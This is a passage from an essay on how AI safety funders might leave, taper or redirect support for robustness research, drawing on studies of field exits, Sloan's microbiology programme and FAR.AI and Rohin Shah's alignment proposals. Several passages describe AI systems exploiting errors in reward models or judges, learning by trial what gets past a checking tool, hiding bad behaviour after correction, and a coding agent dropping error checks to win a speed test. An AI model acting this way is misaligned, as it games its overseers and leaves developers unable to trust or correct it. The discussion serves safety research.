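An organisation can be in the same position as a student. If one foundation supplies most of its budget, that foundation can't leave without closing it. In a 2026 request for proposals on effective giving, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the funder tried to prevent this. It aimed to supply at most 50% of an established organisation's operating costs and made its grants non-renewable by default. Such rules make a later exit less painful, but they also favour topics that other donors already support. A group working on something nobody else will fund can't raise the other half.

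A funder's exit can also hurt applicants who prepared proposals when more money was on offer. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) invited proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, with a deadline of 6 February 2026. It planned to give $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Nineteen days after the deadline, it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It promised to keep evaluating the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer of them than planned.

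Coefficient Giving lists the fund as inactive since 30 March and still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gives no reason for the closure in its notices, so the closure isn't evidence that academics, or anyone else, had taken over the work. The foundation could have spared applicants some of the trouble by deciding the fund's future before inviting proposals.

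### What happens when a field loses a leader

A funder might fear that a field will collapse if its best people leave. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied the most extreme kind of departure, death. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Using an algorithm that groups papers by subject, they found 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They then compared changes in publishing there with changes in 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had survived.

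After a star died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield with 100 papers, not counting the star's own, their output would fall from 11 to about 9 and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The overall increase of 5.2% is too uncertain to rely on, but the subfields clearly didn't collapse.

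Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. Many of these papers were important. The number of newcomers' papers among the most cited 1% of all papers rose by about 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter hardly changed. The newcomers wrote about the subfield's central topics, but drew on outside literature and mostly didn't build on the star's work.

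Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. They found little sign that the stars had kept people out directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars had sat on the NIH panels that judge grant proposals, and another three had edited journals.

When a foundation stops funding robustness research, the leading researchers are still there, so newcomers have no vacancy to fill and the burst of fresh work may not follow. The losses among co-authors seem more likely to recur, since people who depended on the foundation could also publish less. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences where people collaborate differently.

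The study is still a useful warning against judging an exit by the number of papers published afterward. A field can publish as much as before while building on quite different ideas, which seems to have been healthy in medicine. If safety-minded people leave robustness research, the number of papers may not fall, but the few that dealt with reward models or wrong goals may disappear.

Newcomers may also replace safety researchers more slowly than they replace biologists. After a leading researcher died, newcomers' output rose by 22% in subfields whose papers were less closely related and by 7% in more tightly focused ones, although this difference was not statistically significant. Research on the alignment-specific version of a problem is usually narrow, and outsiders have to learn why it matters before they can contribute.

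A leader's influence over a field can also outlast their presence. After a leading scientist was gone, newcomers' output rose by 14% if few of the scientist's co-authors had sat on NIH grant panels but didn't rise if more had, although the second estimate is very rough. A safety funder's former grantees may similarly go on reviewing papers and designing tests after its money has gone. The funder's influence over what the field measures therefore declines more slowly than its funding, and it may not notice the loss for years.

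### A foundation that built a field and left

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation built a research field that it did not intend to support forever. In 2004, it began paying for research on microbes in homes, vehicles, water systems and other places that people build. The programme lasted 15 years and awarded $51 million, with a median grant of $125,000. Its aims, according to the foundation's page *Microbiology of the Built Environment*, included creating a research community that would "endure beyond the program's timeline" and attracting dedicated money from federal agencies.

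Hicks, Coil and colleagues (2019), in *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding on research community*, looked for that community in coauthorship records. One of their measures was density, the share of all possible pairs of researchers who had published together. Density reached about 10% among the funded researchers, which in a group of 400 would be roughly 8,000 of the 79,800 possible pairs. It stayed below about 2.5% among 698 other researchers who often published in the same journals.

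This probably overstates Sloan's success. Hicks and colleagues mostly counted researchers as funded if they had written at least two of the programme's papers, so the group was bound to look well connected. Hicks and colleagues' university had also received seven of the awards. Their data end in 2018, before anyone could see how the community managed without Sloan.

Sloan prepared its exit over several years. The Sloan Foundation (2017) gave $1 million in "final renewed support" to a research centre at the University of Oregon, which it had helped to found in 2010. The grant was partly meant to help the centre find a sustainable way to pay for itself. Two years later, Sloan paid for a meeting of 27 people at the Banbury Center in New York State. The center's agenda, *Microbiology of the Built Environment* (2019), lists the challenge of keeping up the field's long-term momentum as one of the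 subjects.

Work in Mind's *US researchers to investigate built environment microbial communities to support healthier buildings* (2022) reports that the National Science Foundation gave a new centre on the subject $26 million in federal money over five years, with a possible five-year extension. That is $5.2 million a year, compared with an average of $3.4 million from Sloan.

Sloan was only partly responsible for this. Research on microbes was already growing quickly, and the COVID-19 pandemic made people much more interested in what lives in buildings. The new centre also has a more practical purpose. Sloan wanted to understand the ecology of indoor microbes, while the centre is developing diagnostic tools and building designs that keep harmful ones out. Even after a successful handover, the new sponsor may fund research on a different question.

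Robustness differs from Sloan's field because companies and academics were working on it before most of the known safety grants began, so a donor can leave at least the mainstream version without arranging a handover. Sloan's experience is more relevant to a neglected alignment topic that a safety foundation builds from very little and hopes to pass on. That foundation should expect to stay for a decade or more and spend part of that time looking for a successor.

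### Tapering grants

The gentlest way to leave is to reduce payments over a few years. If a lab receives $300,000 a year and the funder pays 75%, 50% and 25% of that over the next three years, the funder spends $450,000 that could have gone elsewhere. In return, students can finish, researchers can publish their data and the lab has time to find another sponsor.

Some grants taper on their own because labs spend them slowly. Chaowei Xiao's lab still had most of its grant left after 19 months, so a funder should check unspent balances before adding a final grant.

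Tapers often fail because labs don't expect the funding to end. If a foundation has already followed one "final" grant with another, a lab has little reason to look for a new sponsor. If the funder cuts everything a lab does equally, the professor may protect the projects that are easier to publish and drop an unusual one that mattered for safety. The funder can avoid this by tying the last payments to particular students and projects.

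Reducing safety funding gradually doesn't preserve the safety version of a subject for long. In Myers's data, even successful targeted grants stopped affecting scientists' choices after four to five years. Researchers may keep their jobs, but they are likely to return to questions they would have chosen anyway.

### Paying only for the neglected variant

A foundation can instead stay in the field but decline to fund the work academics already cover, much as Open Philanthropy did with the narrower terms of its 2025 call. EA Funds is doing something similar on a larger scale. At least for now, its new fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where those risks overlap with AI.

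This preserves more than a taper does, because the foundation stays in contact with experienced researchers and keeps learning what the field can and can't do.

This mostly takes up the funder's staff time, since someone has to read each proposal closely enough to tell whether it addresses the variant. Applicants have an incentive to describe their usual work in the funder's vocabulary. One safeguard is to ask for an early result that ordinary robustness research would not produce, such as a test of a reward model under deliberate attack.

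A narrow call can also attract too few good proposals. Myers's results suggest that most applicants will come from research areas very close to the call's topic, however much money is offered. A call on the robustness of AI judges should therefore use skills that people who attack language models already have. If it requires several new skills, the foundation may have to pay for training first or accept weak projects.

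If the foundation funds only one variant of a problem and is wrong about which variant matters, it will stop seeing proposals that could have corrected the mistake. It could set aside a tenth of the budget for projects outside its definition with a good argument for why they matter.

### Benchmarks, workshops and prizes

A funder that no longer pays for a field's ordinary research can still try to influence what academics work on. The early OOD baseline and ImageNet-C show that a good test can attract many researchers who never receive safety funding.

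Suppose a benchmark costs $1 million to build and $200,000 a year to maintain. If it raises c from 2.5% to 3% in a topic with $200 million a year of mainstream money, it adds $1 million of relevant work each year. After maintenance, the gain is $800,000 a year, so the benchmark pays for itself in 15 months. Nobody could measure a rise that small directly, but the funder could count the papers that use the benchmark and ask whether their methods also work on the systems it worries about.

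Benchmarks preserve some of the funder's influence over what a field measures, but only while someone maintains them. A poorly chosen benchmark can also do harm for years, as Kang and colleagues' results on unforeseen attacks suggest. A foundation that leaves after launching a benchmark won't be there to replace it when researchers learn to score well on it without solving the underlying problem.

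A workshop costs much less than a benchmark and keeps people in contact. Sloan's 2019 meeting brought together microbiologists, engineers, doctors and a researcher from the US Environmental Protection Agency for three days of talks. Workshops also give students somewhere to present work that a main conference might reject. They fail when the same people meet every year and nobody else changes what they do, and this failure is easy to miss.

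Prizes attract funders with doubts about a field because the sponsor pays only if somebody succeeds, so the entrants carry the risk. But researchers who would have to change direction give up the most to enter and have the least chance of winning. If money does as little to make biomedical scientists change direction as Myers found, and AI researchers are at all similar, a prize will mostly reward groups already close to the problem. It may still be useful for getting them to finish and publish a result they would otherwise have set aside.

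### Keeping a few experts and a way back

A foundation that stops funding a topic altogether can still pay two or three people to watch it. They would read new papers, repeat important tests and report any safety question that academics had dropped.

The earlier figures roughly show what such a team is worth. Leaving topic A completely when c was really 1% did as much harm as taking $5.7 million a year from topic B. Suppose the watchers cost $300,000 a year and would spot the mistake after two years, while the funder alone would take five. They would prevent three years of loss, or about $17 million. Over five years they cost $1.5 million, so they are worth paying for if the chance of such a mistake is above roughly 9%. The logarithmic curve exaggerates the loss, so the true threshold is somewhat higher.

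This assumes that useful work restarts as soon as the money returns. Sloan's programme made its first awards in 2004, but its first papers appeared in 2008. Machine learning moves faster, and a returning funder would find many people who know robustness in general. Training specialists in an abandoned variant could still take years. The watchers therefore have to look for signs that appear earlier than a fall in publications, because papers in Sloan's programme came two to three years after the research behind them.

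The foundation should write down its conditions for returning before it leaves. It might return if fewer than three groups without safety funding are still working on the neglected variant, if a major public sponsor cancels its programme, or if a new team can easily break the defences that companies use for their AI judges. It should also reserve money for returning. Otherwise, the watchers' warning will have to compete for funding with topics that already have grantees and staff to argue for them.

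Watchers who stop doing research gradually lose the ability to tell a serious gap from an unfashionable one. If their jobs depend on finding gaps, watchers also have a reason to find some every year. Part-time appointments for active researchers would help with both problems, because these researchers would keep their skills and could earn a living even if the topic had no gaps.

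## Where the money and researchers could go

Leaving an absorbed problem does good only once the funder's money achieves more elsewhere. The case for leaving robustness therefore depends on whether researchers on another topic could put the money to better use.

### Limiting the damage instead of preventing the failure

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), FAR.AI favored work on fault-tolerant alignment over adversarial robustness, which it considered a crowded area that had made only modest progress despite a lot of attention. Fault-tolerant alignment means methods that keep an AI system to its intended goals even when the system can fool some of the AI models that train or check it. FAR.AI called this work "highly neglected and plausibly tractable", but said the approach still needed a more solid foundation.

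Research on both topics is meant to stop a system from exploiting its helpers, so the two are easier to compare than most. A funder only has to judge where the next project is more likely to help, without deciding which danger is worse.

FAR.AI compares improving robustness to fixing security holes in a program, and fault tolerance to limiting what an intruder can do after finding one. Developers still need a core they can trust, but a small core is easier to protect than a large system.

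One such limit is isolation. If a tool only inspects a finished system, the system shouldn't be able to query the tool, and developers shouldn't train on its results. Otherwise the system could learn by trial and error what gets past the tool. Companies may find this rule hard to keep because they won't want to scrap an expensive system over one failed check. They will probably adjust the training and test again, which gives a bad system another chance to pass each time.

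Developers could also use several different helpers. If three helpers each miss 20% of attacks, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three when their mistakes are independent, but 20% do when the same attacks fool all of them. Real helpers are probably somewhere in between. FAR.AI's attack on KataGo won only about 3% of its games against two other Go programs when used unchanged, but a Go player on the team needed just a few games to adapt the strategy and win frequently against one of them.

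Isolation is only partly possible when a helper supplies the training signal, so FAR.AI suggests putting less pressure on the helper. Developers could first train a model to imitate people, then generate N answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. With N = 1 this is pure imitation. A larger N improves the score but makes the chosen answer more likely to exploit an error in the reward model. Developers can choose how much risk to take by setting N, although a large N needs too much computing power.

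Developers could also undo the habits a system learns by exploiting its judge, which normally persist. FAR.AI proposes correcting the judge, returning the system to an earlier saved version and training it again. The judge then only has to avoid repeating the mistake. If the retrained system behaves very differently from the first one, the first was probably exploiting an error. This would make training slower, and the slowdown would roughly indicate how much the judge's weakness matters.

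FAR.AI asked people to be selective about robustness work rather than abandon it. It saw gaps in work on unrestricted attacks, on systems that resemble future AI, and on training that rules out only catastrophic mistakes. As an example of the last, it described a self-driving car whose reward model wrongly favours circling the block when certain stickers are in view. This error would be annoying but not fatal as long as the model still strongly penalises crashes. FAR.AI was recruiting for the agenda it described, so it had some incentive to find the agenda promising.

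### Is fault tolerance really neglected?

Ordinary training from human feedback, which uses fresh ratings, already tolerates many faults, and companies have commercial reasons to reduce the number of ratings it needs. If this is what fault tolerance means, mainstream research has absorbed much of it too. FAR.AI's claim that fault tolerance is neglected is more convincing for unusual measures, such as rewinding, and for tasks where people can't reliably judge the answers.

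A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains a language model on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model as a helper. Its mathematics starts from the same objective as training with a reward model, so the language model may still learn to exploit errors in what those choices imply. Methods in which AI systems help to oversee other AI systems still use helpers.

How much this matters depends on whether correcting a judge that rewarded bad behaviour removes the behaviour or teaches the model to hide it better. If the correction removes it, the mistake took only some time and some extra ratings to fix. A funder could pay for an experiment that trains some models with rewinding and others without, then tests how often each kind deceives a new judge.

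One safety argument against making every AI system robust is that people might be able to jailbreak a system into admitting that it secretly broke into a server. Overseers can therefore benefit from a weakness in the main system, but usually not from one in the judge, so funders should count grants for robust judges separately from grants for robust chatbots.

FAR.AI's work has since spread well beyond both topics. In 2025 it held a policy conference in Washington, where more than 150 people discussed subjects such as chip exports and data-centre security. This shows that the alternatives to robustness research include non-technical work, though it doesn't test whether fault tolerance was a good bet.

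### When the best topics are full

A field with thousands of researchers has too many people for everyone to work on the favourite topics, so it also needs topics that a laboratory of a dozen would rightly skip to focus on its few best ideas. On this argument, robustness can belong in the field even if it is nobody's first choice.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* repeats an older estimate of about 300 full-time technical safety researchers, from a time when a single machine-learning conference had drawn 30,000 attendees. If the field grew to 10,000 people and 5% to 10% of them worked on robustness, there would be 500 to 1,000 robustness researchers. Someone could support having that many and still think that robustness should never get more than a tenth of safety research.

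Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 people want to enter safety research and the favourite topic has enough supervisors for 120. Each year, a supervised newcomer to that topic does one unit of good, an unsupervised one does 0.2, and a newcomer to robustness does 0.5. If all 400 choose the favourite topic, they do 120 + 56 = 176 units a year. If 280 of them go into robustness instead, they do 120 + 140 = 260. So most of the newcomers should go into the second-best topic, even though each does half as much good there as a supervised newcomer does in the favourite.

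If there were enough supervisors for everyone, the favourite topic would produce 400 units, so training supervisors might be a better use of money than ordinary research on either topic. Experienced robustness researchers are obvious candidates, although they would first need time to learn the new subject.

The argument from size is stronger for people than for money. An absorbed field already has professors, many with other sponsors, so a newcomer can often join a robustness lab without a safety grant. Safety funders would do more by steering that newcomer towards a better question, for example by funding a small project on reward models. A safety course could partly do the same by teaching robustness through the cases that matter for alignment.

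### What a topic needs before it can use money

A neglected topic with a large budget may still have few projects ready to start. In its guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy (2025) advised people choosing between areas to avoid those where it had set a high bar. For one area, it warned that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. A shortage of people who can judge proposals limits spending, just as a shortage of researchers does.

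The foundation was willing to consider planning grants of three or six months in that area. The grantee would use the time to develop the idea, consult advisers and look for co-founders or partners, and in rare cases run a small pilot. Planning grants are a cheap way to find out whether a topic has room for more money. If ten of them produce only two good projects, the topic isn't ready for $20 million, even if it looks neglected.

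The guide also includes some areas where robustness researchers would have a head start. One of the favourites is estimating how likely rare misbehaviour is. As with adversarial attacks, average performance reveals little about the worst cases. If a system behaves badly on one input in ten million, a million random tests have only about a 10% chance of finding a single case. Researchers would instead estimate the probability from the structure of the model's internal activity.

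Other promising work needs resources that universities lack. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thinks some of the most valuable alignment research requires models close to the frontier, a lot of computing power and software for large-scale training. He therefore thinks AI companies are much better suited to it, and expects it to yield fewer papers per dollar. He would still like academics to try, because universities and nonprofits are so much bigger than the companies' research groups.

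Researchers could also move to AI companies. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah said company safety teams were probably the biggest influence on what makes AI systems safer at a technical level. Demand there was shifting towards software engineering, though research judgement still mattered, and Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Such a move helps donors because the company pays the salary, but it gives the researcher less freedom because the company also chooses much of the work.

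There is no neutral ranking of these destinations. Open Philanthropy's list reflects what one funder's staff believed in 2025. Shah thought many of its topics were good targets, but he would have set different priorities.

### Which topic will companies take up next?

When Open Philanthropy posted its guide on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Shah complained that it contained little about how to build a system that does what its developers intend. Most of the areas it covered concerned testing or understanding systems. He wanted more work on two methods, and the debate that followed was mostly about whether companies would develop them anyway.

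The first was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers, a judge picks the better one, and training rewards the winner. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge can assess work too difficult to check alone.

The second belongs to a family of methods that judge a system by how it works rather than by its results. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* illustrates the difference with a search engine. A developer can train the engine to return pages that users rate highly. Or the developer can define a good way of judging a page, with questions such as whether its author is an expert, and train the engine to answer those questions. The first engine might learn to return misleading pages that users like, while the second engine's training encourages this less.

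Shah's version, MONA, trains an agent on one step at a time. An overseer rates each step by how good it seems for the future, without waiting to see what it leads to. Suppose the overseer gives a coding agent 8 points for including error checks and 5 for leaving them out. The program runs faster without the checks, so it scores 9 instead of 4 on a later speed test. An agent trained on the speed test learns to leave out the checks, while one trained with MONA learns to include them.

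The overseer can also be wrong. In Shah's example, an agent is booking a restaurant table and the overseer mistakenly approves clicking on "Menu". The overseer should then approve going back, and next time should approve "Book". The agent wastes some clicks but isn't useless. This loss is an example of an alignment tax, the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safer.

A commenter called Fabien, apparently Fabien Roger, doubted that more work on either method would help much. He argued that researchers who care only about capabilities would find and use the methods if they improved products, and that companies would otherwise ignore them because the evidence that they reduce risk was weak. He said his confidence was low, and later added a note that he had been at least somewhat wrong.

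His argument is easier to assess as a product of two probabilities. Early safety work matters only if companies wouldn't otherwise have the method ready in time and would use it once it exists. For a method that obviously helps products, there may be a 10% chance that companies wouldn't have it ready and a 90% chance that they would use it, which gives 9%. For a costly method, the two figures might be reversed, which also gives 9%. Early work is worth most between these extremes. If each company has a reason to use the method, but there is a 50% chance that it won't be ready and an 80% chance that companies would use it, the product is 40%.

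In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah puts MONA in this middle region. He thought companies could use it almost immediately, but that their first attempt would go badly if nobody had worked out beforehand how the overseer should give approval. He also thought they might never connect their problems with the training method. In his example, a coding agent leaves out error checks, which causes failures months later, and the company fixes each failure separately without seeing the common cause.

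He accepted that debate didn't work yet and thought the main obstacle might be that models weren't capable enough. He gave it a better than even chance of decent results in at least one area by the end of 2025. But he expected it to involve many fiddly design decisions, and experiments that train several models against each other are expensive, so he would weakly bet against capability researchers taking it up on their own.

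Roger was open to early investment in principle. He was more enthusiastic about unlearning, because he thought companies would settle for something worse if nobody else developed it, and would switch once a clearly better method existed. He also wanted experiments that show when the lack of a simple precaution leads to disaster. He and Shah eventually agreed that the guide left out some valuable kinds of debate research.

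Two informed people could therefore agree on most of the technical facts and still disagree about whether companies would absorb a topic. That is a reason to ask about each part of a topic separately. Companies will probably improve the quality of their training data without help from donors. They have less reason to check whether debate prevents subtle cheating that standard quality tests miss, and both men wanted someone to study that.

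Shah is also more willing than some of his colleagues to support a method that has a good general argument but no impressive use yet, because he expects people to find better uses for it. A funder will miss such methods if it demands a finished plan. To avoid paying for them indefinitely without results, it makes sense to agree at the start on what the method should achieve within, say, two years.

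### If AI systems do the well-specified research

A topic may also need less human work because AI systems do more of it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* ranks kinds of research by how easily people can evaluate the results. Results are easiest to evaluate when success means raising a number. Experimental alignment research is harder, and conceptual research is harder still, because often the only way to check it is for people to think about it.

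Absorbed problems include many of the tasks that are easiest to automate, because their results are easy to check. For example, a standard set of attacks gives a first check on whether a new defence for CIFAR-10 raises robust accuracy. AI systems therefore seem likely to take over this work earlier than work on poorly defined problems, which suggests that safety funders should be even less willing to pay people for it. Nobody has tested this inference about where donors should give. FAR.AI came close to it in 2023, when it expected that automated research would make robustness cheaper to study and that far more money would go to the problem as AI systems became more valuable.

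Automation could reverse the advice in the earlier allocation example. At c = 1%, the $200 million of academic money in the crowded topic bought $2 million of relevant work, and the advice was to add safety money. If automation made that work ten times cheaper, the same spending would buy the equivalent of $20 million, more than all the safety money in both topics. The advice would then be to move all safety money out of the crowded topic, provided that automation did not also make work on the other topic cheaper.

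But automation could also reduce c. AI systems that can easily raise a benchmark score will produce many papers about that benchmark, and few of them may matter for reward models or wrong goals. An automated researcher could also exploit a flawed test, much as a language model exploits its judge. Someone would still have to decide what to measure and check whether a better score means anything. Automated research would also help attackers, so defenders would gain a lasting advantage only if they found something like modern encryption, which has withstood decades of attempts to break it.

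Automation might also help neglected topics. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated experimental researchers to test and improve methods, such as scalable oversight and deception detection, that people need to evaluate the harder, conceptual work. A donor could prepare by paying people to turn a vague question into an experiment with a trustworthy test, and by reserving some money for the computing time to run it repeatedly. Plaut's harsher version of CoinRun is small enough to be a sensible first candidate.
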